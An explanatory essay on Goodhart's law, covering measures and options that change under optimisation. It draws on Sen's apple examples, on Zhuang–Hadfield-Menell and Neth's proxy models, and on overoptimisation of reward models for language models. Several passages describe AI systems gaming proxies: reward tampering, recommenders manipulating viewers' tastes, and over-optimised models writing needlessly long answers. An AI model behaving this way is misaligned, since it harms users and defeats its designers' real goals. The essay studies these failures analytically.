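# Objectives that change under optimisation: when maximising a measure alters the measure or the options

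## What maximising takes for granted

Maximising means choosing the option that scores highest on some measure. A shopper who buys the cheapest kettle is maximising, as is a school that moves its best teachers into the exam years, or a computer program that repeatedly adjusts itself to get a better score. Economics and machine learning both build on this idea, mostly without comment. It assumes that the measure and the options stay the same during the process of choosing, but often they don't. Pupils drill for the test, and viewers acquire a taste for whatever a website keeps showing them. When a bus company cuts a quiet route, the passengers buy cars, and a year later no one would use the route if it were restored.

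The measure is the quantity that the chooser maximises, such as a test score, a star rating or a count of clicks. The true goal, often called "true utility" in formal models, is what the people who set the measure want, such as pupils who understand algebra or viewers who are glad they watched. True goals are hard to write down and harder to observe, so people nearly always use a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal. Limited time and money explain part of the gap between the two. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of scientific journals, which would ideally know whether a study will replicate before accepting it but can't find out in time. Similarly, a standardised test can include only a limited number of questions.

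The option set is the list of alternatives available at a given moment. The optimiser is whatever searches that list for higher scores, such as a person, an institution, a training process or an AI agent.

### The two assumptions, written out

Write A for the option set, a for a single option and m(a) for its score. Ordinary maximisation is then one instruction:

choose the a in A with the highest m(a).

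The instruction to maximise m over A doesn't specify a time for either the measure m or the set of options A. It makes sense only if both are the same before and after the choice, or if nothing after the choice matters.

If the measure depends on the choice, m becomes mₐ, the set of scores that holds after the chooser takes option a. "Highest score" is then ambiguous, because one could score each option a by m or by mₐ, and the two rankings may disagree.

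Or suppose the next option set depends on the choice:

Aₜ₊₁ = f(Aₜ, aₜ).

The options available tomorrow depend on today's options and which one the chooser takes. Even if every option's score stays the same, taking the top-scoring one each day can be a mistake, because it may lead to poor options later.

### A video service

Suppose a video service has one viewer and can show her documentaries or gossip. She always rates documentaries 6. She rates gossip 4 at first, but after one period of it she is used to it and rates it 9 from then on. The service plans for three periods.

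| What the service shows | Total, by ratings given at the time | Total, by her first ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries throughout | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |
| Gossip throughout | 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Gossip once, then documentaries | 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 | 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 |

Gossip beats documentaries 22 to 18 on the ratings the viewer gives at the time, and no mixture of the two scores higher. But gossip loses 12 to 18 on her first ratings. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The results differ only because a different version of the viewer does the rating, and the instruction to maximise doesn't specify which version to use.

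The length of the plan matters as well. Over a single period, documentaries lead 6 to 4 in both columns. Over two periods, gossip is already ahead by ratings given at the time, 13 to 12, because its second score of 9 more than makes up for its first score of 4. The viewer will also end up approving of whichever the service picks. After a spell of gossip she prefers gossip, 9 to 6, and after a spell of documentaries she prefers documentaries, 6 to 4, so asking her at the end whether the service chose well doesn't help much.

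The service may have corrupted her, but people come to like opera in much the same way, and the numbers would be the same in either case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a similar example, showing that influence that seems sinister can seem desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story.

Now suppose that the documentary makers leave the business in the meantime. The service shows gossip in the first period, thinks again, and decides that her first ratings were the ones to go by. Had the makers stayed, it could switch back and finish with 16. With them gone, the option set has shrunk from two items to one and the total is 12. (By the ratings given at the time, their leaving costs nothing, since a service that went by those ratings would never have switched back.)

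The shrinking list does harm even when tastes don't change. Suppose a different viewer always rates gossip 4. Showing gossip by mistake for one period loses 2 points if the documentary makers are still there afterwards and 6 points if they aren't.

### Training on a reward

Machine learning does this kind of maximising on a very large scale and has its own terms for it. In reinforcement learning, the branch concerned with systems that act, the system is in a state (say, what the viewer has watched so far), takes an action (choosing the next video) and moves to a new state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each state. The standard aim, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over some number of steps. Here A is a set of policies, and m(a) is the expected total reward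 of policy a. During training, the system acts, the reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. This process repeats many times.

Nobody can write down a reward function for much of what people want from AI, such as helpful answers, so engineers derive one from human ratings. Raters score or compare sample answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. Engineers then train the original AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Those scores are a proxy for the ratings, which are themselves a proxy for the true goal.

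Both columns of the video table occur in practice. A recommender system typically gets its reward from clicks or other engagement. Each click reflects the viewer as she is at that moment, so Carroll and colleagues place such systems in the left-hand column. A reward model that engineers learn once, at the start, and then optimise for a long time is closer to the right-hand column, on one reading of how the method works. Engineers can build either kind of system without noticing that they have chosen between the two.

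The trained system won't be a perfect maximiser. Maier, Maier and David (2025) give the reasons in *Take Goodhart Seriously*: the best policy may lie outside what the model can represent, the training data are a finite sample of the world, and the search stops before it reaches the optimum. They also observe that if a system has enough influence on its surroundings, changes to its parameters during the search also change its objective function. For simplicity, they keep to the static case, where the objective function stays fixed, as does most of the field.

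### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, links her sentence to the observation that measuring something changes how people behave.

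The economist Charles Goodhart had worded the law a little differently in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first to mention the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his version: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Goodhart was thinking of the relationship between the amount of money people hold and their incomes and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), he called the law a "jocular footnote" and restated it from memory in a stronger form, which specified control by a government and dropped "tend to".

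Goodhart's sentence is about a relation between two quantities that held until someone tried to use it for control, while Strathern's is about a measure that stops being a good one, for whatever reason. Hers is more quotable but less precise, and people now use it for at least three failures with different causes.

Sometimes the proxy was incomplete when it was chosen, and nothing has changed since. The optimiser has simply searched hard enough to find the options where the missing part matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Where such errors are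 common enough, the highest-ranked options tend to rank highly because of the error.

Sometimes a measure tracks the goal well enough until people begin to maximise it. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a teacher who correctly notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. Pupils then ask questions for the marks, including some that get in the way of learning, and the number of questions no longer indicates learning as it did before. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the same problem for a predictor trained on honest data. People later alter their inputs, at some loss to themselves, because they know the predictor will be used to judge them.

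Maximising a measure can change it even when nobody is gaming it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, gives the example of a navigation app that names the fastest road out of a concert. If enough drivers believe the app and take that road, it jams.

Sometimes the options changed, as when the documentary makers left. Strathern's wording hardly covers this case, since the measure may be as good as it ever was. But from outside it looks much like the others, because the score went up for a while and the people who set the measure got a result they didn't want.

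### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) is the best-known attempt to classify the forms of the law. In their model, a regulator wants to achieve a goal G, can see only a proxy M, and keeps the states of the world that score above a threshold on M. The paper distinguishes four ways the link between M and G can fail.

Regressional Goodhart is a case of an incomplete proxy, and it requires only noise. If M = G + noise, then picking a high M selects for both a high G and a lucky error. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. An option that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, and an option that scores 6 is worth 3. Both scores overstate the value, but the higher-scoring option is still the better bet. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height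 alone, and rates this the easiest variant to beat, because the chooser can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to mark the score down. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no one can avoid it. I think both are right in different senses, because correcting the forecast doesn't remove the noise.

Extremal Goodhart also involves an incomplete proxy. People learn the relation between M and G from ordinary cases, but selection pushes into extreme ones. Taller people are better at basketball, but very tall people, as Manheim notes, tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limit, so the relation between recorded speed and damage changes where the damage is worst. In both examples, optimising reaches cases where the old relation never held, without altering anything.

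In causal Goodhart, the measure begins to change because the regulator acts on the system instead of only selecting from it. For example, a planner uses a model of local wind speeds to site many windmills, and the windmills slow the wind. A teacher who coaches pupils in test-taking weakens the correlation between two tests that used to agree, and one who changes the grades removes it entirely. When an AI system changes its own score in this way, it is called reward tampering.

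The label covers some cases that fit better under another heading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies it to a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising against that model makes answers longer but no better. But the model still scores any given answer as it did before, and length was never the same as quality, so in this report's terms it is an incomplete proxy. According to the paper, such cases should behave much like the regressional kind.

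Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. The usual example, whose history is doubtful, is the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. This is mostly another case of the measure changing, because dead cobras stopped indicating fewer live ones. In one sub-type, the options change instead, because an agent who knows which measure the regulator will use can select among them beforehand. For example, a recruitment agency that knows an employer will hire on test scores can choose which candidates to send. The test works as it did before, but the employer is choosing from candidates the agency has already selected.

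*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that its "regressional" category doesn't seem to fit what the original law was about. The second criticism seems fair, because ordinary noise makes a score disappointing even when no regularity collapses.

The scheme is less useful for cases where optimisation changes the options. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that a regulator who intervenes changes the state space, but they focus on the resulting error in the proxy. In their basic model, the regulator sets one threshold and makes no later choice that it could affect. They come closest to covering such cases in a footnote on evolution, where the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next, but they set this aside as unnecessary for presenting the basic dynamics.

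## Whether a fuller description of the options restores a fixed objective

When someone's choices seem to follow a shifting measure, an observer may have described the options incompletely. A man who buys an umbrella on a wet day and refuses the same umbrella on a dry one still wants the same thing from umbrellas, but an observer who writes down "umbrella" both times has left out the weather. If adding such details always removed the apparent change, changing objectives would mostly be careless labelling, and people could go on maximising a fixed measure over better-described options. Economists and philosophers have debated whether it does for decades, mainly using examples about choosing fruit and cake.

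### The polite guest

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the act of choosing can matter in its own right, for two reasons. Preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it, and people often have to choose before they have made up their minds.

To see the first reason at work, take a dinner guest who would like an apple. The basket holds two, a and b, and she can also take nothing, n. She takes a. On another evening a is the only apple left, and she takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. Write C(S) for what she chooses from a set S:

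C({a, b, n}) = a

C({a, n}) = n

These choices violate contraction consistency, also known as Chernoff's condition or property α, which requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset that contains it. Here a is chosen when b is available, but n is chosen over a when b is removed.

No fixed score can produce both choices. If she always takes the option with the highest m, her first choice means that m(a) is at least as high as m(n). On the second evening she rejects a and takes n, so m(n) must be higher than m(a). Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) point out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* that contraction consistency is one of the weakest conditions economists place on rational choice. Her choices therefore also violate the stronger conditions in general use.

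The guest's choices show menu dependence, in which an option's worth depends on what else is on offer. In chooser dependence, it depends on who is choosing. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) combines the two in a story about Mike, a guest who would like an apple.

| Situation | Options | What Mike does |
|---|---|---|
| Two apples on the plate | apple, apple, nothing | Takes one |
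| One apple on the plate | apple, nothing | Takes nothing |
| The host hands him the last apple | apple, nothing | Accepts |
| A drunk guest hands him the last apple, shouting about good manners | apple, nothing | Declines |

Mike takes an apple when there are two but leaves the last one, which is menu dependence. He accepts the last apple when the host picks it for him, which is chooser dependence. But he refuses it when a drunk guest picks it for him, so a description that records only the menu and whether Mike chose for himself would make him inconsistent again.

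Sen's formal treatment gives each menu its own preference ranking. As Jullien summarises one of the theorems, if the ranking is the same for every menu then so is the pattern of choice, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a guest takes an apple whenever there is one and otherwise prefers pears to plums. Her choices fit a single ranking: apple, pear, plum. But she might rank plums above pears whenever apples are available, and her choices wouldn't show it because she would take the apple. Consistent choices therefore don't prove that the measure behind them is fixed.

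### Choosing without a complete ranking

Sen's second reason, that people may have to choose before they can rank everything, requires a distinction between optimal and maximal options. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option in the set. It is maximal if no other option in the set is better. A maximal option may not be optimal when the chooser can't compare some of the options. In the traditional example, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it can't rank them. Neither haystack is optimal, since the ass can't judge either to be at least as good as the other. But both are maximal and starving isn't, so the ass would avoid starvation by choosing any maximal option.

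A numerical score can't represent this distinction, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Suppose a guest prefers a large pear to a small one and can't compare an apple with either. For the apple and the large pear both to be acceptable, they would need equal scores, and so would the apple and the small pear. The two pears would then have equal scores, even though the guest prefers the large one.

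Settling for a maximal option still doesn't make the polite guest consistent. If the ranking is fixed and nothing in the full basket is better than apple a, then nothing in a smaller basket is better either. An incomplete ranking can explain a guest who takes the last apple on Monday and leaves it on Tuesday because he can't decide, but not one who leaves it every time for a reason. Her ranking has to vary with the menu. Sen argues that a suitably general theory of maximising can accommodate people like her, and according to Jullien one of his theorems shows that maximising can remain possible under menu-dependent preferences even where optimising isn't. Such a theory has to give up some of the regularity that choices have in standard models.

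### The reply

The obvious reply is that the guest had different options on the two evenings, an apple from several on the first and the last apple on the second. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, answers Sen in this way, arguing that Sen's examples leave out features that matter to the choice and that the inconsistencies disappear when the descriptions include them. If "an apple from several" scores 3, "nothing" scores 2 and "the last apple" scores 1, the guest takes the highest-scoring option on both evenings, and the scores don't change. On this view her goal was fixed, and a score for fruit alone was an incomplete proxy for it.

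The reply is most convincing when the menu carries information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell an example from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), in which a customer offered steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then remembers that there are also frog's legs and snails, and the customer switches to steak. He believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he wants steak only from a good restaurant. Suppose good steak is worth 10 to him, bad steak 0 and fish 6. If he thinks the chance of good steak is one half, steak is worth 5 on average and he orders fish. If the longer menu raises that chance to 80 percent, steak is worth 8 and he orders it, though his tastes haven't changed.

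Bhattacharyya and colleagues also generalise the reply. For each option, they group the possible menus so that choosing the option from any menu in a group is the same kind of act, given what the chooser cares about. Each new option is the old option together with one of these groups. Taking an apple from two, five or ten would be one new option, and taking the last apple would be another. They prove that choices that were consistent under the old descriptions stay consistent under the new ones, and that choices that broke contraction consistency can become fully consistent, so that one ranking explains them all.

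### How much description is too much

The result depends on how finely one groups the menus. If all the menus are in one group, the new options are the same as the old ones. If each menu has its own group, the description of an option includes everything else on offer, and violating consistency becomes what Bhattacharyya and colleagues call "a logical impossibility".

Suppose a guest takes an apple from a tray of two, refuses one from a tray of three and takes one from a tray of four, all on a whim. If we describe each option by its whole tray, we can score whatever he did 1 and everything else 0, which makes him a perfect maximiser. No description appears on two trays, so the scores can't conflict, but for the same reason we can't use them to predict what he will do with five apples. The list of options also grows quickly. Ten different pieces of fruit can make up 1,023 baskets, and each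 piece appears in 512 of them, so there are 5,120 separate options to score.

Triviality is one of Baccelli and Mongin's main objections to the reply in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021). They discuss a guest in Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) who, out of politeness, always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small, medium and large piece, she takes the medium one, but offered only the small and medium, she takes the small. One repair describes each option by what she gets and what it leaves for the other person. The small piece then becomes a different option when a large piece is on the plate. The two sets of options no longer overlap, so contraction consistency never applies and holds trivially.

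They make the same complaint about a repair they credit to Neumann, which labels the pieces "largest", "next-to-largest" and "smallest". They seem mistaken here. The two-piece plate offers the largest and the next-to-largest, and the three-piece plate offers both of those and the smallest, so one set does contain the other. The guest takes the next-to-largest each time, so she passes a test she could have failed. The label also predicts that she will take the next-to-largest of five pieces.

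So a redescription can have content if the same descriptions recur. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, develop this idea into a theory in which people rank bundles of properties instead of individual options. Their character Polite Pauline cares about the size of a fruit and about whether taking it is polite, meaning that it isn't the last of its kind. She ranks any polite choice above any impolite one, and within each group she prefers bigger fruit. From a basket of two small apples and one big banana, she takes a small apple.

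Six bundles cover every basket, including baskets Pauline has never seen. Offered one medium pear and two small bananas, she should take a banana. With a second medium pear in the basket, she should take a pear. If she takes the pear from the first basket, the theory is wrong about her. Dietrich and List warn against letting the modeller use every logically possible property, since enough properties can explain almost anything. They also observe that their model can be read as either a fixed ranking of options that change with the context or a changing ranking of options that stay the same. Pauline's choices can't show which reading is correct, because both imply the same behaviour.

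Another repair leaves the scores and descriptions unchanged but shortens the list of options. The guest first rules out anything that manners forbid, then takes the best of what remains. Sen analyses self-imposed constraints of this kind, and Bossert and Suzumura later developed a version for social norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that Bossert and Suzumura's version assumes the norm always overrides preference. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last mango, although he would have left the last pear.

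All these repairs require some knowledge of what the chooser cares about. An observer who has never heard of the rule about last apples has no reason to distinguish "the last apple" from any other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that if the choices then look inconsistent, the observer can conclude only that the descriptions fail to capture the guest's concerns, that her choices are inconsistent given those concerns, or both. They therefore think redescription supports Sen's 1993 argument that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without looking at something beyond the choices, such as goals, values or norms.

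Even complete knowledge of how someone behaves may not tell us what to maximise on their behalf. Dietrich and List describe another guest, Weak-willed William, who is as polite as Pauline until someone puts out chocolate-covered fruit. The smell makes him lose his inhibitions, and he takes the biggest piece he can. If we added "near chocolate" to the descriptions of his options, a single ranking could fit everything he does. But a host who wanted to do well by him would still have to choose between the ranking he has near chocolate and the one he has away from it.

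### Adding a person's preferences to the state

Engineers can do the same when a viewer's tastes change as she watches, by adding her current tastes to the state on which the system acts. The reward function can then be one fixed rule that takes her tastes as an input, much as the score for "the last apple" depends on what else is on the tray. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this proposal either contains an answer with no argument for it or contains no answer, depending on how one reads it.

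On the first reading, the rule scores each step by the tastes the viewer has at that moment. For the video service described earlier, this means showing gossip throughout, though the proposal includes no reason to ignore her first ratings. On the other reading, the rule could use any of her tastes. These may differ between the start and the end of a single step, and tastes she has at neither point may also matter. A person whom nobody is manipulating can object strongly to a future in which a system manipulates her and she is happy about it. Once that future arrives, the tastes she has then no longer include the objection.

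Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem that closely resembles the whole-menu description. Suppose someone has chosen an objective that scores complete histories, including everything the system did and every preference the person had along the way. Then some ordinary problem with a fixed reward function has the same best policies. In that problem, the state contains the entire history so far, and the only reward comes at the last step and equals the score the objective assigns to the history. For the video service, three periods of gossip would get a final reward of 22 by her ratings at the time, or 12 by her first ratings. The theorem applies to both objectives, and Carroll and colleagues say it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

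If an objective scores each step by the tastes of the moment, the state only needs to include current tastes. But an objective that depends on the whole history has the same problem as a description that includes the whole tray. With two kinds of video and 30 periods, there are more than a billion possible sequences, and we can't use the score for one to infer anything about the others until someone decides which sequences count as alike.

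A defender of redescription could say that "gossip" is too short a description, and that the option is really "gossip, for a viewer whom the service has taught to like it". Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on incomplete descriptions, though they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts in practice. Even if someone did, the longer description might not settle the matter. The polite guest ranks the full descriptions the same way before and after dinner, with an apple from several above nothing and nothing above the last apple. But the viewer may rate "gossip, for a viewer whom the service has taught to like it" low before she has seen any and high a month later. She is judging the same description both times, so more detail won't reconcile her two ratings, and someone still has to decide which of them counts.

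## When more of the measured thing uses up what is not measured

A measure can fail even when tastes stay the same and everyone agrees on what counts. A university department that counts publications still wants its papers to be original and significant. But its staff have limited time, and hours spent splitting one study into three papers don't go into a better study. The count rises, and eventually the research gets worse. This example comes from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*. It reworks a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), in which a person gives a robot an incomplete goal.

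### The model

A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as happiness or beauty. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function gives the money, time and materials each state requires, and only states within a fixed limit are feasible. Raising any feature raises the cost, so someone at the limit can increase one feature only by reducing another.

True utility depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. The rest are called unmentioned features. Both functions rise with each feature they include. The optimiser moves from one feasible state to another, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible score. The model doesn't specify the route, so the results hold whichever algorithm the optimiser uses.

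Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The best state gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers use revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. Maximising the proxy sets those two features to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. If a service began with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, its total would fall from 16 to about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plots, the total rises at first and later falls, whichever pair of features serves as the proxy.

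### Why unmentioned features fall to their lower bounds

Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. For example, if the proxy counts only happiness and a state has beauty above its lower bound, the optimiser can reduce beauty slightly without changing the proxy score. This frees resources that it can use to increase happiness slightly. The new state is still within the limit and has a higher proxy score, so the optimiser could not have settled on the old one. The same argument applies to any unmentioned feature above its lower bound.

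The proof assumes that all the features draw on the same limited resources. If happiness took only time and beauty took only paint, destroying beauty would free no time for happiness. The proof also assumes that lowering an unmentioned feature never makes a measured one harder to produce. But a department that ruins its staff's health will publish less, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably well even if it counts only papers.

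The theorem also does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives a case where x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither x nor y can fall below zero, the optimiser ends with x = 0 and y = 5, which is the feasible state with the highest true utility.

He also points out that the theorem requires only the proxy, not true utility, to rise with each of its features. A feature the proxy omits could therefore be something nobody wants, such as hours in meetings, and driving it to its lower bound would be a gain. The same observation extends the theorem to proxies that merely correlate with the goal. If true utility is x and the proxy is y, maximising y drives x to its lower bound, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

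### Happiness and beauty

Neth works through an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y. The best state splits the budget equally, so that 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10. That makes x and y about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64.

Now let the proxy be x alone. The optimiser lowers y to 0, where 2ʸ is 1, which leaves 19 for 2ˣ. So x and true utility both end at about 4.25. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3) and the optimiser reduces beauty only when it has to.

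| Happiness | Beauty | True utility | Beauty lost per extra unit of happiness, at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 (the budget has room) |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 11.3 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | none left |

True utility rises while part of the budget is unused, then falls below its starting value. Gaining the last quarter unit of happiness requires giving up two units of beauty.

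Starting from (2, 2), which is worth 4, the same procedure leads to (4, 2), worth 6, and then to the same final state. That state is worth 0.25 more than (2, 2) but less than (4, 2).

Neth distinguishes two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the gap in true utility between the best feasible state and the one the optimiser reaches, here about 2.40. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the final one, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Finding and maximising true utility directly would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.40 of utility.

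The harm in this example occurs because each extra unit of happiness uses up more beauty than the last. If each unit of happiness always used up one unit of beauty, the total would stay the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise suggest that harm occurs when extra amounts of a feature become less valuable or use up more of everything else.

### When the loss has no limit

Their second theorem gives a condition under which maximising a proxy is arbitrarily harmful. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, concerns the set of states that are within the cost limit and have at least a given level of true utility, ignoring the lower bounds. This set must be compact for every level. A set of this kind is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. So anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually exceeds the cost limit or makes the world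 worse than the chosen level.

According to the theorem, Compactness holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall low enough. Happiness and beauty meet the condition. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimiser would give up ten more units of beauty to gain about 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would end near −5.7.

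Neth's first objection is that the lower bound may not be low enough. With beauty's lower bound at zero, a start at (2, 2) ends in a gain even though Compactness holds. In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by NeurIPS, one reviewer had already summarised the theorem as roughly the claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The recommender example has no such region. A negative amount of diversity would use up as much of the limit as a positive amount of the same size, so the optimiser stops at zero and the total ends at 14.1, however low the lower bounds are.

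People can also set lower bounds themselves. If planning rules kept beauty at 2 or above, the optimiser would finish at (4, 2), and a world that started at (3, 3) would lose nothing.

His second objection is that Compactness excludes every true utility function that has a worst possible level. If things can't get worse than some level, all affordable states are at least that good, and without the lower bounds those states stretch down forever. Neth's counterexample puts x + y through an S-shaped function,

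1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which keeps every value between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and the optimiser still abandons a better state for a worse one, but Compactness now fails. (The amount lost does change. From (3, 3), true utility falls only from 0.998 to 0.986.)

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that strong optimisation can be catastrophic even when true reward always lies between −1 and 1. Their argument doesn't require measured and unmeasured things to share a budget. It concerns a world where the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing and the present is worth much more. A robot that acts at random falls over and changes very little, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit it, and the result is probably close to worthless for its designer. To prevent this,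 a proxy has to contain a great deal of information about the true reward. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable outcomes.

### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth proposes two conditions in place of Compactness. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. An optimiser that maximises the proxy settles only where all the unmentioned features are at their lower bounds, so it can't settle on a best state. Neth defends the condition by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed sum, where the best division would give something to at least one party without a representative.

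This shows only that the optimiser misses the best state. The state it reaches may still be better than the present one. Minimal Balance holds in the happiness example wherever the world starts, including at (2, 2).

Actual Balance holds when some feature the proxy leaves out is now above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. No state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). For the department, the condition means that no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing the significance its papers have now.

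Both conditions assume less about true utility than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking, which can be incomplete. Both conditions still hold for the S-shaped function.

But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem shows that the feature ends at its lower bound, and the condition is that any such state is worse than the present. The condition is more useful for checking whether a particular proxy omits something whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. This is easy to judge for clean water, but harder for features that nobody has thought of, which are the most likely to be missing from the proxy.

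All these results concern where the optimiser ends up in the long run, if it settles, and not how soon it gets there. Neth acknowledges that predicting the speed would require further assumptions about the route. A school that maximises test scores for two years may stay on the rising part of the curve throughout, or its pupils may be worse off from the first week. Both outcomes are consistent with Actual Balance. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, which makes it hard to plan when to stop.

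### Goods that can be excessive

The original model assumes that more of every feature is always better, even if each extra amount adds less value than the last. Few goods are like that. Beyond some point, more salt, sleep or medicine has no benefit or does harm.

Let x now be the length of an answer and y the care taken in checking it, with the same budget as before. Suppose extra length is useful up to 3 and makes no difference after that. Starting from (3, 3), optimising the proxy "longer is better" never raises true utility, which stays at 6 until the budget is used up and then falls as extra length replaces checking. It ends at 3, compared with 4.25 in the original model.

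If each unit of length beyond 3 does as much harm as an earlier unit did good, true utility ends at 1.75. This harm doesn't require a trade-off. With an unlimited budget, checking could stay at 3 while the answer kept getting longer, and true utility would fall without limit. So a proxy that includes every feature can still fail if more of each feature always raises its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that in other experiments the optimised models produced very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

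Renaming the feature "suitable length" would make more of it better again. As with the last apple, the new description helps only if someone knows which length is suitable. That depends on the question and the reader, so suitable length is much harder to measure than length.

A target range can reduce the pressure on features the proxy leaves out, but it doesn't protect them. Suppose the best length is known to be 3, and the proxy is closeness to that length. The proof of the first theorem no longer works, because once the length is right, removing checking can't raise the score. From (2, 2), the optimiser can go to (3, 2) and stop. But it would score just as well at (3, 0), because the proxy doesn't include checking. If the target is set too high, at 4.2, reaching it leaves only 0.70 for checking.

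### Over-optimised reward models

The rise and fall in the happiness table also appears when engineers train language models on a learned reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured it in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

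They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. The gold score then followed these formulas:

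best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early gain and β controls the later loss. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little.

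Noise alone, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, doesn't explain the fall, because the higher-scoring answer would still be better on average. The paper attributes the fall mainly to unusual answers, on which the proxy was unreliable, and compares this to the omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But the shape of the curve doesn't show which qualities of the answers got worse. The experiment also left out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

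*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

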